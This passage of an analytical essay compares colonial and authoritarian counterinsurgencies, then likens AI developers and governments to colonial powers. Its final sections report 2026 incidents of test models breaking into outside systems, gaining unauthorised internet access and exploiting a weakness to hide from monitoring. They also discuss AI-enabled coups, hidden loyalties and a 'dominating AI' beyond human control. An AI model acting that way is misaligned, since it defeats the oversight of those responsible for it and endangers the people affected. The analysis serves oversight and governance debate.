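Varnava questions whether Britain decolonised Cyprus at all, since two foreign governments made the decision and Britain kept land there. His first point concerns who chose independence, but British rule over most of the island ended regardless. His second point is stronger, because if withdrawal means giving up sovereignty, Britain withdrew from about 97 per cent of Cyprus and stayed in the rest. The land it kept included the places its armed forces valued most, and most of the people who had resisted British rule lived outside it.

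Some MPs doubted that Britain needed sovereignty even over the bases. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1960), one pointed out that the United States operated bases all over the world as a tenant, and that local opposition had driven Britain out of Suez. But the bases in Cyprus have lasted far longer than the rights Britain and France obtained by agreement elsewhere. France left Mers el-Kébir in 1968, and Britain's defence agreement with Malaya ended in 1971. Sovereignty probably helped, because Cyprus had no lease to cancel or refuse to renew. It cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain wanted to leave in 1974 and stayed largely to satisfy the United States.

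## Whether authoritarian states stay where democracies leave

Britain and France, both democracies, gave up all five territories. No dictatorship fought any of these wars, so there is no comparison to show whether democratic politics made them leave. Merom's main cases have the same limitation, since France and Israel were both democracies. If authoritarian governments leave just as often in similar circumstances, then elections, conscripts' families and a free press matter less than these cases suggest.

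Zhukov (2011), in *Counterinsurgency in a Non-Democratic State*, used Lyall and Wilson's data to compare success rates since 1917. Autocracies won 42.8 per cent of their campaigns, democracies 29.7 per cent, and regimes in between 32.8 per cent. Democracies and autocracies tend to fight different kinds of war, which may explain part of the gap. Over the whole period since the early nineteenth century, 53 per cent of democracies' campaigns took place during foreign occupations, compared with 31 per cent for other governments. An occupying army usually knows the country less well than a government fighting at home, and it can withdraw to its own country.

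### What comparisons of regimes have found

Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objected that most earlier research had looked only at democracies. Using insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, he matched democratic campaigns with authoritarian ones that resembled them in other ways likely to affect the result. He found no relationship between democracy and either the outcome or the length of the war.

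Foreign occupation alone probably does not explain the 13-point gap in the simple count. Democracies fought as occupiers 22 percentage points more often, so occupiers would have to win about 60 points less often than governments fighting at home to produce a gap that large. This check is rough because the two sets of figures cover different periods. Either other differences between the wars also mattered, or democracy has a modest effect that is hard to detect among the matched cases.

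In *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* (2013), Getmansky asked which governments face insurgencies. Rebels may avoid challenging a government that they expect to fight well, and a government that expects to fight badly can offer concessions before a war starts. The governments that do fight could then have similar chances of winning, even if regime type had a large effect on which governments faced a war. She compares studying only these governments to testing vitamin C only on people already in hospital with flu, which would miss any effect the vitamin had in keeping people out of hospital.

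Getmansky's data cover countries with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007, and include conflicts that killed as few as 25 people in a year. One of her measures of democracy is the size of the group whose support a leader needs to stay in office. Governments that needed a large group were about half as likely to face a new insurgency as similar governments that did not. She attributes this to public services, which leaders have more reason to provide when they must please many people. But neither this measure nor a country's overall democracy score had a clear effect on who won. Limits on the executive, such as strong legislatures and courts, affected neither the outbreak of insurgencies nor their outcomes.

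That last result counts against the idea that parliaments stop armies from winning, but it is weak evidence about the states in this section. Getmansky left out foreign interventions, and her matching discarded most of the Soviet and Chinese years because no democracy resembled those countries closely enough. Her argument also assumes that governments can predict roughly how a war will go, but French ministers in 1954 did not foresee what seven years of fighting in Algeria would do to French politics.

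Asal, Deloughery and Sin (2016), in *Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency*, found that states lost much more often when they combined democratic procedures with political inclusion, which broadly means giving a country's different groups a share in power. Neither feature made a difference on its own. The researchers argue that this is because inclusive democracies are less willing to be as ruthless as suppression requires.

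France is hard to classify on this basis. It had competitive elections, but before 1958 it gave Algerian Muslims far less than an equal vote, so it looks inclusive only if we ignore the colony. The French army's conduct in Algeria also does not fit the idea that democracies are unwilling to be ruthless.

*Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao, 2026) considers two explanations for why democracies are less likely to win long wars. Their armies may become less effective as a war goes on, or their leaders may be slow to admit defeat because of audience costs, the political penalty for quickly breaking a public commitment. Nakao modelled both mechanisms mathematically and found that they lead to similar predictions about military strategy, which makes it hard to tell them apart empirically.

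Zhukov's figures for counterinsurgencies fit the same pattern. Half of the democracies' victories took less than two years, and 90 percent took less than five and a half. For autocracies, the figures were about four years and fifteen years. Audience costs would also help explain why France, whose ministers had publicly ruled out talks, took so long to leave Algeria.

| Study | Conflicts | Aspect of democracy | Finding |
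|---|---|---|---|
| Lyall | Insurgencies, 1800–2005, including those against foreign occupiers | Democracy compared with autocracy | No effect on outcome or duration |
| Getmansky | Insurgencies, 1950–2007, without foreign interventions | Overall score, size of the leader's support group, limits on the executive | A large support group halves the risk of insurgency; no clear effect on victory |
| Asal and colleagues | Counterinsurgency campaigns | Democratic procedures and political inclusion | Harmful only in combination |
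| Nakao | Wars in general, through theoretical models | Pressure from citizens and performance of soldiers | Either could explain why democracies lose long wars |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Asal and colleagues report an effect that appears only when two features occur together, and an overall democracy score can hide such an effect. A study that includes foreign occupations also tests something different from one that excludes them.

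None of the studies directly measures whether a government stayed after it won. Kenya could count as a victory in Lyall and Wilson's coding, although Britain left seven years later. Democracy could therefore have no effect on who wins but a large effect on whether the winner keeps the territory. Individual cases are more useful for testing the second effect.

### Authoritarian counterinsurgency as a type

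Ucko (2016), in *Regimes and Revolt*, describes the usual image of authoritarian counterinsurgency as dead civilians, burnt-out villages and a population living in fear. Byman (2015), in *‘Death Solves All Problems’*, argues that authoritarian governments can repress on a vast scale, move whole populations, collect excellent intelligence and counter war weariness in ways that democracies cannot. But they often cannot rely on their conscripts, their politicised armies produce poor officers, and corruption and fear make it harder to learn from mistakes. They may also find it harder to make peace deals.

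Zhukov distinguishes between shelling and deportation. A local commander can order the shelling of a village, and often does so because his troops are too weak to fight at close range. Deporting a district requires political approval, lists of names, control of the roads and a large staff. Only a strong state can do this, and many dictatorships are too weak. When the Soviet government deported the Chechens and Ingush in February 1944, it spent five months planning and used 119,000 secret police personnel to move about 478,000 people.

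By Zhukov's count, Russia and the Soviet Union won 18 of the 21 campaigns they had completed since 1917, a far better record than that of autocracies in general. That total includes several short peasant revolts of the early 1920s, and only two of the conflicts on Zhukov's list were on foreign soil. War on the Rocks describes the authoritarian record as a whole as "almost as good as that of democracies". This is hard to reconcile with the simple count above and suggests that the ranking depends on which wars a researcher includes.

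The table compares the cases discussed below. Many of the figures are estimates, and those for Tibet are especially uncertain.

| Conflict | Main fighting | State's forces | Deaths and deportations | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine | 1944–50 | Army units, secret police troops and local battalions; 14,128 killed | About 110,000 killed in 1944–46 by Soviet count; 175,063 deported by 1952 | Soviet until 1991 |
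| Lithuania | 1944–53 | Secret police troops and local auxiliaries | About 20,000 partisans killed; over 100,000 people deported | Soviet until 1990–91 |
| Tibet | 1956–62 | About 40,000 troops in the invasion of 1950, more during the revolt | Disputed; tens of thousands on most accounts | Still Chinese |
| Chechnya, second war | 1999–2009 | 80,000–100,000 at the start of 2000 | Up to 25,000 civilians killed, on some estimates | Still Russian |
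| Afghanistan | 1979–89 | About 100,000 troops; 15,051 killed | Perhaps a million Afghans killed; about five million refugees | Soviet troops left in February 1989 |
| East Timor | 1975–99 | Over 30,000 troops in the late 1970s | At least 102,800 deaths from violence, hunger and illness | Independence vote in 1999 |

### Western Ukraine and Lithuania

The Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) wanted an independent Ukraine and fought the Soviet forces that were driving out the Germans in 1944. German intelligence estimated that the UPA had 80,000 to 100,000 fighters that May. In *Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency*, Zhukov (2007) describes how secret police troops blockaded villages, searched houses, took insurgents' families hostage and displayed the bodies of executed suspects. The Soviet government also banned the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church and shut down nationalist printing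 presses.

Much of this effort achieved little. In July 1946, three quarters of the 3,753 operations in the region produced no result. According to Soviet records, 476,360 "bandits and others" died, surrendered or were detained between 1944 and 1946. That is about five times the German estimate of the UPA's strength, so a large share were probably civilians.

In March 1947 Moscow transferred control of the campaign against the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) from Nikita Khrushchev, the Ukrainian party leader, to the security ministries, which expanded their network of informants. Security forces killed the UPA's commander, Roman Shukhevych, in March 1950. A few months later the movement's leaders ordered its remaining units to demobilise. The campaign was not entirely secret, as The New York Times noticed a large deployment to the Carpathian mountains, but this had no visible effect on Soviet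 policy.

The Lithuanian partisans, often called the Forest Brothers, had about 30,000 fighters at their peak in 1945. The Soviet authorities recruited local auxiliaries against them, offered amnesties, and gave land to poor peasants, whom they later forced into collective farms. In the spring of 1949, 76,000 troops deported 89,874 people from Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in three days. Soviet newspapers described the partisans as bandits, and few foreigners could visit to check.

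Zhukov dates the end of the Lithuanian insurgency to 1948. That seems too early, because the partisans formed a united command in February 1949 and the police did not capture its leader, Jonas Žemaitis, until 1953. Early end dates like this make Soviet victories look quicker than they were.

### Tibet and Chechnya

Chinese troops invaded Tibet in October 1950, and the Tibetan government accepted Chinese sovereignty the following May in return for promises of autonomy. Revolts began in the eastern Tibetan areas in 1956, after the Communist Party introduced land reform there, and reached Lhasa in March 1959. The Chinese army crushed the revolt, and the Dalai Lama fled to India, followed by about 80,000 Tibetans. A Chinese military document that guerrillas later captured reportedly recorded 87,000 enemies "eliminated" in central Tibet by the autumn of 1960. The Chinese word can include people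 captured or wounded, so the figure is not a reliable death toll.

China kept almost all foreign reporters out of Tibet, and it had Tibetan allies. Some aristocrats worked with the new administration, and many peasants received land taken from monasteries and nobles. The Panchen Lama, the most senior religious figure to remain in Tibet, supported Chinese rule but sent the leadership a long criticism of its policies in 1962. The party removed him from office in 1964 and later imprisoned him. This is an extreme example of the poor feedback that Byman and Zhukov describe. Poor feedback damaged Chinese rule but did not bring it close to collapse.

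Russia lost its first war in Chechnya (1994 to 1996). Television showed the destruction, soldiers' mothers travelled to Chechnya to fetch their sons, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election. His government agreed a ceasefire with the separatists and withdrew its troops. When Russia invaded again in 1999, it restricted journalists' access, and in 2001 a state-controlled company took over NTV, the main private television channel. Bombardment destroyed much of the capital, Grozny. Troops then searched villages, often with poor intelligence, and many of the men they took away disappeared.

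The government also changed who did the fighting. In 2000 it put Akhmad Kadyrov, a Muslim cleric who had supported the separatists in the first war, in charge of Chechnya. Thousands of former rebels joined the forces loyal to him. After insurgents killed him in 2004, his son Ramzan took control of these forces and later became president. The government officially ended the operation in April 2009, although some insurgents fought on elsewhere in the North Caucasus.

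### Afghanistan and East Timor

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a communist government. They took most of the places they attacked but could not hold the countryside. Guerrillas rested and trained in Pakistan and received weapons paid for by the United States and Saudi Arabia. In November 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev told the Soviet leadership that his soldiers had occupied almost every piece of ground in the country at some time, yet the rebels still controlled most of it. The leaders agreed to withdraw within about two years.

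The Soviet Union never claimed sovereignty over Afghanistan, so it could leave without giving up any territory. It also left behind an allied government, led by Mohammad Najibullah, which survived until 1992. The case is more like Indochina than Algeria because the Soviet Union had failed militarily and could leave on tolerable terms.

East Timor is a much closer parallel to Algeria. Indonesia invaded the former Portuguese colony in December 1975 and annexed it the next year. Its army used local militias and informers, and forced much of the population into camps, where tens of thousands died of hunger and disease. By the 1990s only a few hundred guerrillas remained in the mountains, with almost no weapons from abroad. Indonesia largely closed the territory to outsiders until 1989. In 1991 a British cameraman filmed soldiers shooting mourners at the Santa Cruz cemetery in Dili, and the footage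 made East Timor a lasting problem for Indonesian diplomats.

President Suharto still kept the territory for another six and a half years. He resigned in May 1998 during an economic crisis, and in January 1999 his successor, B. J. Habibie, offered the East Timorese a vote. In August 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia and so chose independence. The army and its militias killed over a thousand people and burned most of the towns, until foreign pressure made Habibie admit an Australian-led force. Indonesia, which had all but won the war twenty years earlier, gave up its claim in October.

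### What took the place of voters

By Zhukov's figures, the Soviet Union lost 14,128 men fighting the UPA in western Ukraine and 15,051 in Afghanistan. It never seriously considered giving up western Ukraine, but it left Afghanistan after nine years. Casualties do not explain this difference. Soviet society had changed a great deal between the two wars, but the government also valued the two territories very differently.

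The opinions of senior officials mattered most. Khrushchev lost control of the Ukrainian campaign after security chiefs in Moscow criticised his strategy. The dispute was about how to fight, and repressive methods continued after his removal. In the Afghan war, by contrast, generals and diplomats told the leadership that more fighting would not help.

Soldiers' families had some influence even without a vote. Soviet newspapers reported little about deaths in Afghanistan, and officials discouraged relatives from naming the country on gravestones. Families wrote to the authorities anyway. The Soviet official Anatoly Chernyaev recorded in his diary that the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, read some of these letters aloud to the Politburo in October 1985. Gorbachev already wanted to end the war, so the letters may have done more to persuade his colleagues than to change his own mind.

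Money mattered most clearly in East Timor. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998, and the government depended on foreign lenders. Habibie and his advisers objected to subsidising the province for years if it was likely to leave anyway. In the model, the holding cost g was high and the benefit b was small, and the crisis made the difference harder to ignore.

Gorbachev and Habibie had not started the wars they ended. A leader who began a war has to admit a mistake to stop it, while his successor can blame him for the war. Portugal left its African colonies after a coup in 1974 removed the government that had insisted on keeping them. But a new leader can also escalate a war. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in August 1999 and gained much of his early popularity from the second war in Chechnya.

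The Soviet decision to leave Afghanistan and the Indonesian offer to East Timor both came before free elections. The last Soviet troops left a month before the Soviet Union's first competitive national election, and Habibie made his offer five months before Indonesia's. Both governments were becoming more open, however, so these cases do not show what a fully closed dictatorship would have done.

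After its political opening in 1998, Indonesia gave up East Timor but kept Papua and Aceh, a rebellious province in Sumatra. An elected parliament and president supported martial law in Aceh in 2003, and the conflict there ended in 2005 with self-government inside Indonesia. The outcomes differed because Indonesia had less at stake in East Timor, which had never belonged to the Dutch colony that became Indonesia and which few Indonesians considered essential to the country.

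The Soviet successes did not outlast the Soviet system either. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and Moscow recognised it in September 1991, after a failed coup had weakened the central government. In Ukraine's referendum that December, more than 97 per cent of voters in the three provinces where the UPA had been strongest chose independence. Soviet repression had ended the insurgency there but evidently not the desire for independence. Britain kept Kenya for seven years after defeating Mau Mau, while the Soviet Union kept Lithuania for nearly forty years after breaking the partisans, a real difference but a much less absolute one than the usual contrast between regimes implies.

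### Adjoining land, isolated insurgents and shared methods

In all four cases where the authoritarian state stayed, the territory bordered the state's core and the state claimed it as its own. Giving up Lithuania in 1950 would have encouraged Latvia, Estonia and Ukraine to demand the same, and would have moved the Soviet frontier away from the Baltic. Trade agreements or bases could hardly have made up for these losses. In the model, V was high and L may even have been negative. Afghanistan also bordered the Soviet Union, but Moscow did not treat it as Soviet land.

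A legal claim to territory was not enough to keep a state there. France governed northern Algeria as part of France, and Indonesia called East Timor its twenty-seventh province, yet both withdrew. A shared land border, settlement by people from the core and fear that other regions would also break away probably mattered more than legal status. It is therefore difficult to credit dictatorship alone for the successes, because democracies also fight hard to keep land that most of their citizens consider part of the country.

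The insurgents in these places were also fairly isolated. After Germany's defeat the UPA received little from abroad, and Polish and Czechoslovak border troops helped close its escape routes. Western agents sent to help the Lithuanians mostly fell into Soviet hands. The Tibetans had more support. The CIA trained a few hundred fighters and supplied a base in Nepal until the early 1970s, but this was tiny compared with the aid reaching Afghanistan. The FLN, by contrast, had two friendly neighbouring states.

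The isolation of insurgents explains military outcomes better than it explains which states stayed. Among the cases in the table, only the Afghan insurgents had large-scale foreign support and a safe base across a border, and they were the only ones an army failed to suppress. Indonesia left East Timor even though the guerrillas there were the most isolated.

Democracies also used many of the methods people associate with dictatorships. Zhukov (2013) finds in *Population Resettlement in War* that combatants forcibly moved civilians in almost a third of counterinsurgency campaigns since 1816. Britain resettled over three times as many people in Malaya as the Soviet Union deported from western Ukraine by 1952. British pseudo-gangs in Kenya posed as insurgents, much as Soviet agents dressed as UPA fighters.

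Most Malayan squatters went to a village a few miles away, while the Soviet government sent families to Siberia or Kazakhstan, typically for decades. Between 75 and 84 per cent of those deported from western Ukraine were women or children under 15. After Hola, British ministers also had to allow for the exposure of further abuses, whereas an authoritarian government had less reason to count future scandals as a burden of staying.

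### Repression or local allies

Zhukov sums up the Russian record as "repression works, but not in moderation". He compared 19 Soviet resettlement operations carried out during or soon after insurgencies. Those followed by ten quiet years moved an average of about 143,000 people, while those followed by more violence moved about 74,000. He concludes that smaller deportations angered the population without cutting the insurgents off from it.

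The comparison does not prove that the scale of the deportations caused the quiet. Zhukov points out that the government could carry out the largest deportations only where it already had control and resistance was low. In those places the insurgency may have been ending anyway. Ten years is also a short period for judging the effect. Chechens returned from exile after 1956, and memories of the deportation helped their leaders build support for independence in the 1990s.

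Violence against civilians deprived the Soviet campaign of useful help. In 1949 a military prosecutor complained that agents posing as UPA fighters were undermining Soviet authority, because villagers often recognised them. The authorities also broke promises of amnesty. Of the insurgents who were killed, were captured or surrendered, the share who surrendered fell from 32 per cent in 1945 to 16 per cent in 1946. A free press might have exposed the broken promises and forced the government to keep later ones.

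*Choosing Violence in Irregular Wars*, which uses declassified documents, finds that the UPA's violent campaign against collective farms gradually turned its rural supporters against it. Soviet recruiters could then find more informants, who, along with captured fighters, led the police to the UPA's leaders. Deportation probably weakened the movement, but the police could not have destroyed it so thoroughly without local help.

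Chechnya offers the best evidence on this question. Lyall studied village sweeps between 2000 and 2005 and found that insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent after pro-Russian Chechens searched a village, relative to similar searches by Russians alone. Chechens knew whom to look for and could make more believable threats. But Lyall also found that fewer attacks came from villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random than from comparable villages that had not been shelled, so local allies cannot be the whole explanation.

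Governments that clearly mean to stay can recruit such allies more easily. They have a low p, the chance of withdrawal in the earlier model of loyalists' choices. French officers' promises to stay in Algeria were less convincing because French voters and politicians were visibly divided. Western Ukrainians and Lithuanians had more reason to believe Moscow would stay, especially once hopes of a war between the Soviet Union and the West had faded. Soviet control of the press probably helped by hiding disagreements among leaders as well as abuses.

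An authoritarian state still has to reward its local allies. Moscow has covered most of Chechnya's budget and let Ramzan Kadyrov run the republic largely as he likes, with his own armed men. Like Britain in Malaya, Moscow defeated an insurgency partly by giving power to the insurgents' local rivals, but it kept sovereignty.

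## Companies and governments as the metropole of the AI systems they deploy

A metropole held its colonies through soldiers, police and officials. A government or company could similarly hold power over people through AI systems that do much of the work those soldiers, police and officials did. The company, agency or army that runs the system and can stop or redirect it would then be in the metropole's position. Withdrawal would mean that this organisation gives up the power it holds over those people through the system.

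AI companies delayed or held back products in 2026, in some cases after their models had done things nobody had authorised. These decisions were not withdrawals in the colonial sense, since no AI company ruled a population, but they are useful evidence of what can make an AI company stop doing something profitable.

| Pressure on the metropole | Nearest counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
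| Soldiers and officials who may refuse orders | Employees; models trained to refuse some requests | Automation may make employees unnecessary, and a developer can retrain a model |
| Voters and parliament | The public, legislatures and customers | Customers can leave, but a rival may then sell them the same thing |
| The treasury | Investors; computing costs | Leaving a costly colony saves money, while holding back a profitable model loses it |
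| Exposure of abuses | Incident reports, outside evaluators, whistleblowers | The deploying organisation holds most of the records |

### Governing without soldiers or officials

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Besides voting, citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army and police. The paper gives the example of "rentier states", which live on oil revenues or similar income and have less reason to listen to the people they govern. A state that taxed the profits of AI systems and used those systems as its civil service could become similarly independent of its citizens.

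Their argument about security forces is closest to the colonial cases. A government cannot badly mistreat the people from whom it recruits its forces, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Units and individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks, and might let a government stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

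*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. Even dictators now depend on many other people, but a leader with an AI workforce loyal only to him would not. A developer might also build systems with a hidden loyalty, or a few executives and officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Even a partly automated army could be dangerous, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces could not intervene. Forethought says its argument concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025.

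The colonial wars support only part of this argument. Conscripts helped to end the putsch of April 1961 by disobeying the rebel generals, and machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would have removed that obstacle. But refusals did little to protect Algerians. Few French soldiers refused to serve, and the army used torture widely. This fits what Kulveit and colleagues say about recruitment, because French conscripts did not come from Algerian villages. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders, which automation would remove, seems to have been a much better check on a coup than on the repression of a foreign population.

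In a colony, automation might matter more through its effect on costs. Suppose a government has already won the fighting, with a yearly benefit b of 8, a holding cost g of 7 and the usual discount rate of 0.05. Its stake V is (8 − 7)/0.05, or 20, so it accepts an exit offer worth 30. If automated patrols and surveillance reduce g to 5, V rises to 60 and the government stays. The numbers are invented, but they show how a cheaper garrison makes it easier to keep a territory after victory.

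The government would also need fewer loyalists. France relied heavily on Algerian auxiliaries, and Britain relied on local allies, to whom it later handed power in Malaya. A government that got its information from sensors and intercepted messages would not have to reward such allies or worry that they were hedging between the two sides. Local allies would then lose the bargaining power that had brought some of them into government.

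### Models trained to refuse

Developers could try to build the capacity to refuse into the systems that replace soldiers and clerks. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, adopted this aim in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its models to have and is used in training them, notes that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

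These intentions are no evidence of how Claude would behave. Anthropic warns in the constitution's preface that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. It also has some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, and an army or intelligence agency might well want one.

Even if the training worked, a model's refusal would be weaker than a soldier's in one respect, because its developer could retrain it to comply. The French army could lock up General de Bollardière for objecting to torture, but it could not change his mind. Anthropic currently gives human oversight priority over Claude's other ethical values, so Claude may decline to do something but should not resist when authorised people stop or retrain it. There are good reasons for this, since a model with mistaken values might otherwise resist correction. But it also means that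 a developer who wanted an obedient model could train one.

Copies of a model share the same training, so a refusal could also be much more widespread than any mutiny. A flaw in that training could also make every copy obey. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, which would reduce this risk. It also wants autonomous military systems to refuse some orders that a commander insists are legal, but expects many people to hesitate to trust machines with such judgements.

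Colonial rule would be a hard case for a model trained in this way. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether those in power gained it fairly and lawfully, whether courts, elections or the press can check them, and whether they act openly. Britain's emergencies had a legal basis, and the French parliament approved the special powers for Algeria. A model might have served both governments if it gave most weight to the metropole's law, but might have refused if it considered whether Kenyans or Algerians could hold their rulers to account. Anthropic largely leaves the model to judge how to weigh these considerations.

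### What employees asked for in July

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its test models had broken into another company's systems, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

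The letter was very different from a mutiny. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out that the employees asked only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. Some of the signatories were themselves giving the orders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis.

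In response to the letter, Anthropic told CNN that it was glad to see broad agreement, and Meta declined to comment, Gold reports. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes a post in which OpenAI said the need to slow down would come "at some point in the future". Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its own training, but it did so after the break-in, so it is hard to credit the letter for the pause.

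Researchers may have more influence through their choice of employer, a choice French conscripts did not have. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

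This influence lasts only while companies need the researchers. According to the letter, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, including much of the signatories' work. Forethought warns that senior leaders might then be the only people with access to the most capable systems, in which case nobody else could object or tell outsiders.

### Incident reports and outside evaluators

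OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Among the cases listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own records, Google disclosed its incidents after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, and Hugging Face itself detected the attack by OpenAI's models. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

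These incidents became public much more easily than abuses in the colonies did. Hugging Face had security staff and could speak publicly, while a detainee at Hola was afraid of what would happen to him after he testified. An AI system that policed a powerless population would produce cases more like Hola. The victims might not know that software had selected them for arrest, and the police force that used it would hold the evidence.

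Outside evaluators can partly make up for this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Evaluators who work inside a company also need its permission unless the law gives them a right of access.

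### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for two weeks in August, as reported in Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, but continued smaller-scale training and testing. It paused again in September after a research model gained unauthorised internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

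On 28 September, during the second pause, news emerged that OpenAI was halting the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers. This is better evidence of employees' influence than the July letter, because the company gave up something specific. But the researchers were advising managers who could have overruled them.

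Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly and warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

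The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. But smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. The voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the legal minimum he proposes. That makes sense if a company can more easily accept a long wait when its rivals have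 to wait too.

These companies all kept their models, could resume work when they chose, and gave no power to anyone else. A closer colonial parallel is Britain's repeal of whipping and collective punishment in Cyprus, which changed how it governed the island without ending its rule.

### Investors, computing costs and rivals

De Gaulle could argue that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, but an AI company that holds back a model usually loses sales. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei admitting to "costly delays" and notes that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company's restraint so soon after listing is some evidence that investors do not decide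 everything, though six weeks is a short time in which to judge their patience.

Financial pressure could favour restraint if accidents drove away customers or led to large damages claims. But higher running costs may have the opposite effect. According to Profile, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added about 20 per cent to the computing power they used. This is part of the formal model's holding cost, g. A more expensive garrison gave a colonial government a reason to leave, but an AI company can also save money by monitoring less.

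Competition makes restraint even harder. The employees wrote in July that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In Africa, by contrast, each empire that withdrew made it harder for Britain to stay. An agreement among AI companies to slow down could put similar pressure on those that refused, but only if most leading developers joined and kept to it.

KTVU reports that Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. British officials also worried about who would gain power after they left. In Kenya, however, they concluded that delay would strengthen radicals and the Soviet Union, so the worry became a reason to leave sooner. thezvi objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race, which weakens its argument for continuing.

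### The White House accord and calls for legislation

Public pressure had produced few binding rules in the United States by early December. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

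The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government, so each company can choose its own. The accord also does not set a single method of testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the approach as corporate self-policing. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October.

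Some company leaders now want stricter rules than the accord contains. In his essay, Amodei proposes letting regulators block the training, release or internal use of dangerous models, and says only a law can ensure widespread compliance. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Legislation could require every American developer to slow down together, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of slowing down relative to domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

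Such laws would do less to restrain a government that used AI to control people itself. Amodei's principles, as Diario TI lists them, apply to companies at the frontier. An army or police force that deploys AI has no customers to lose, and the legislature has to supervise its own executive. The French parliament renewed the special powers for Algeria even after the press had reported torture. People subject to an AI system run from another country would have no vote there. They would depend, as most Algerians did, on voters who had their own reasons for wanting the policy to end.

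## A dominating AI without voters, conscripts or war fatigue

A company can pause its AI models, and a government can order its police to stop using one. Suppose instead that an AI system, or a group of systems, held power over people who could not remove it by force, and that no company or government could stop it. From here on, "dominating AI" means such a system. A pessimist could argue from the colonial withdrawals that it would never give up power:

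1. Late colonial powers left because staying had become too costly at home.
2. A dominating AI would have no voters, conscripts or war fatigue, so it would bear no such cost.
3. Nothing else would make it leave.

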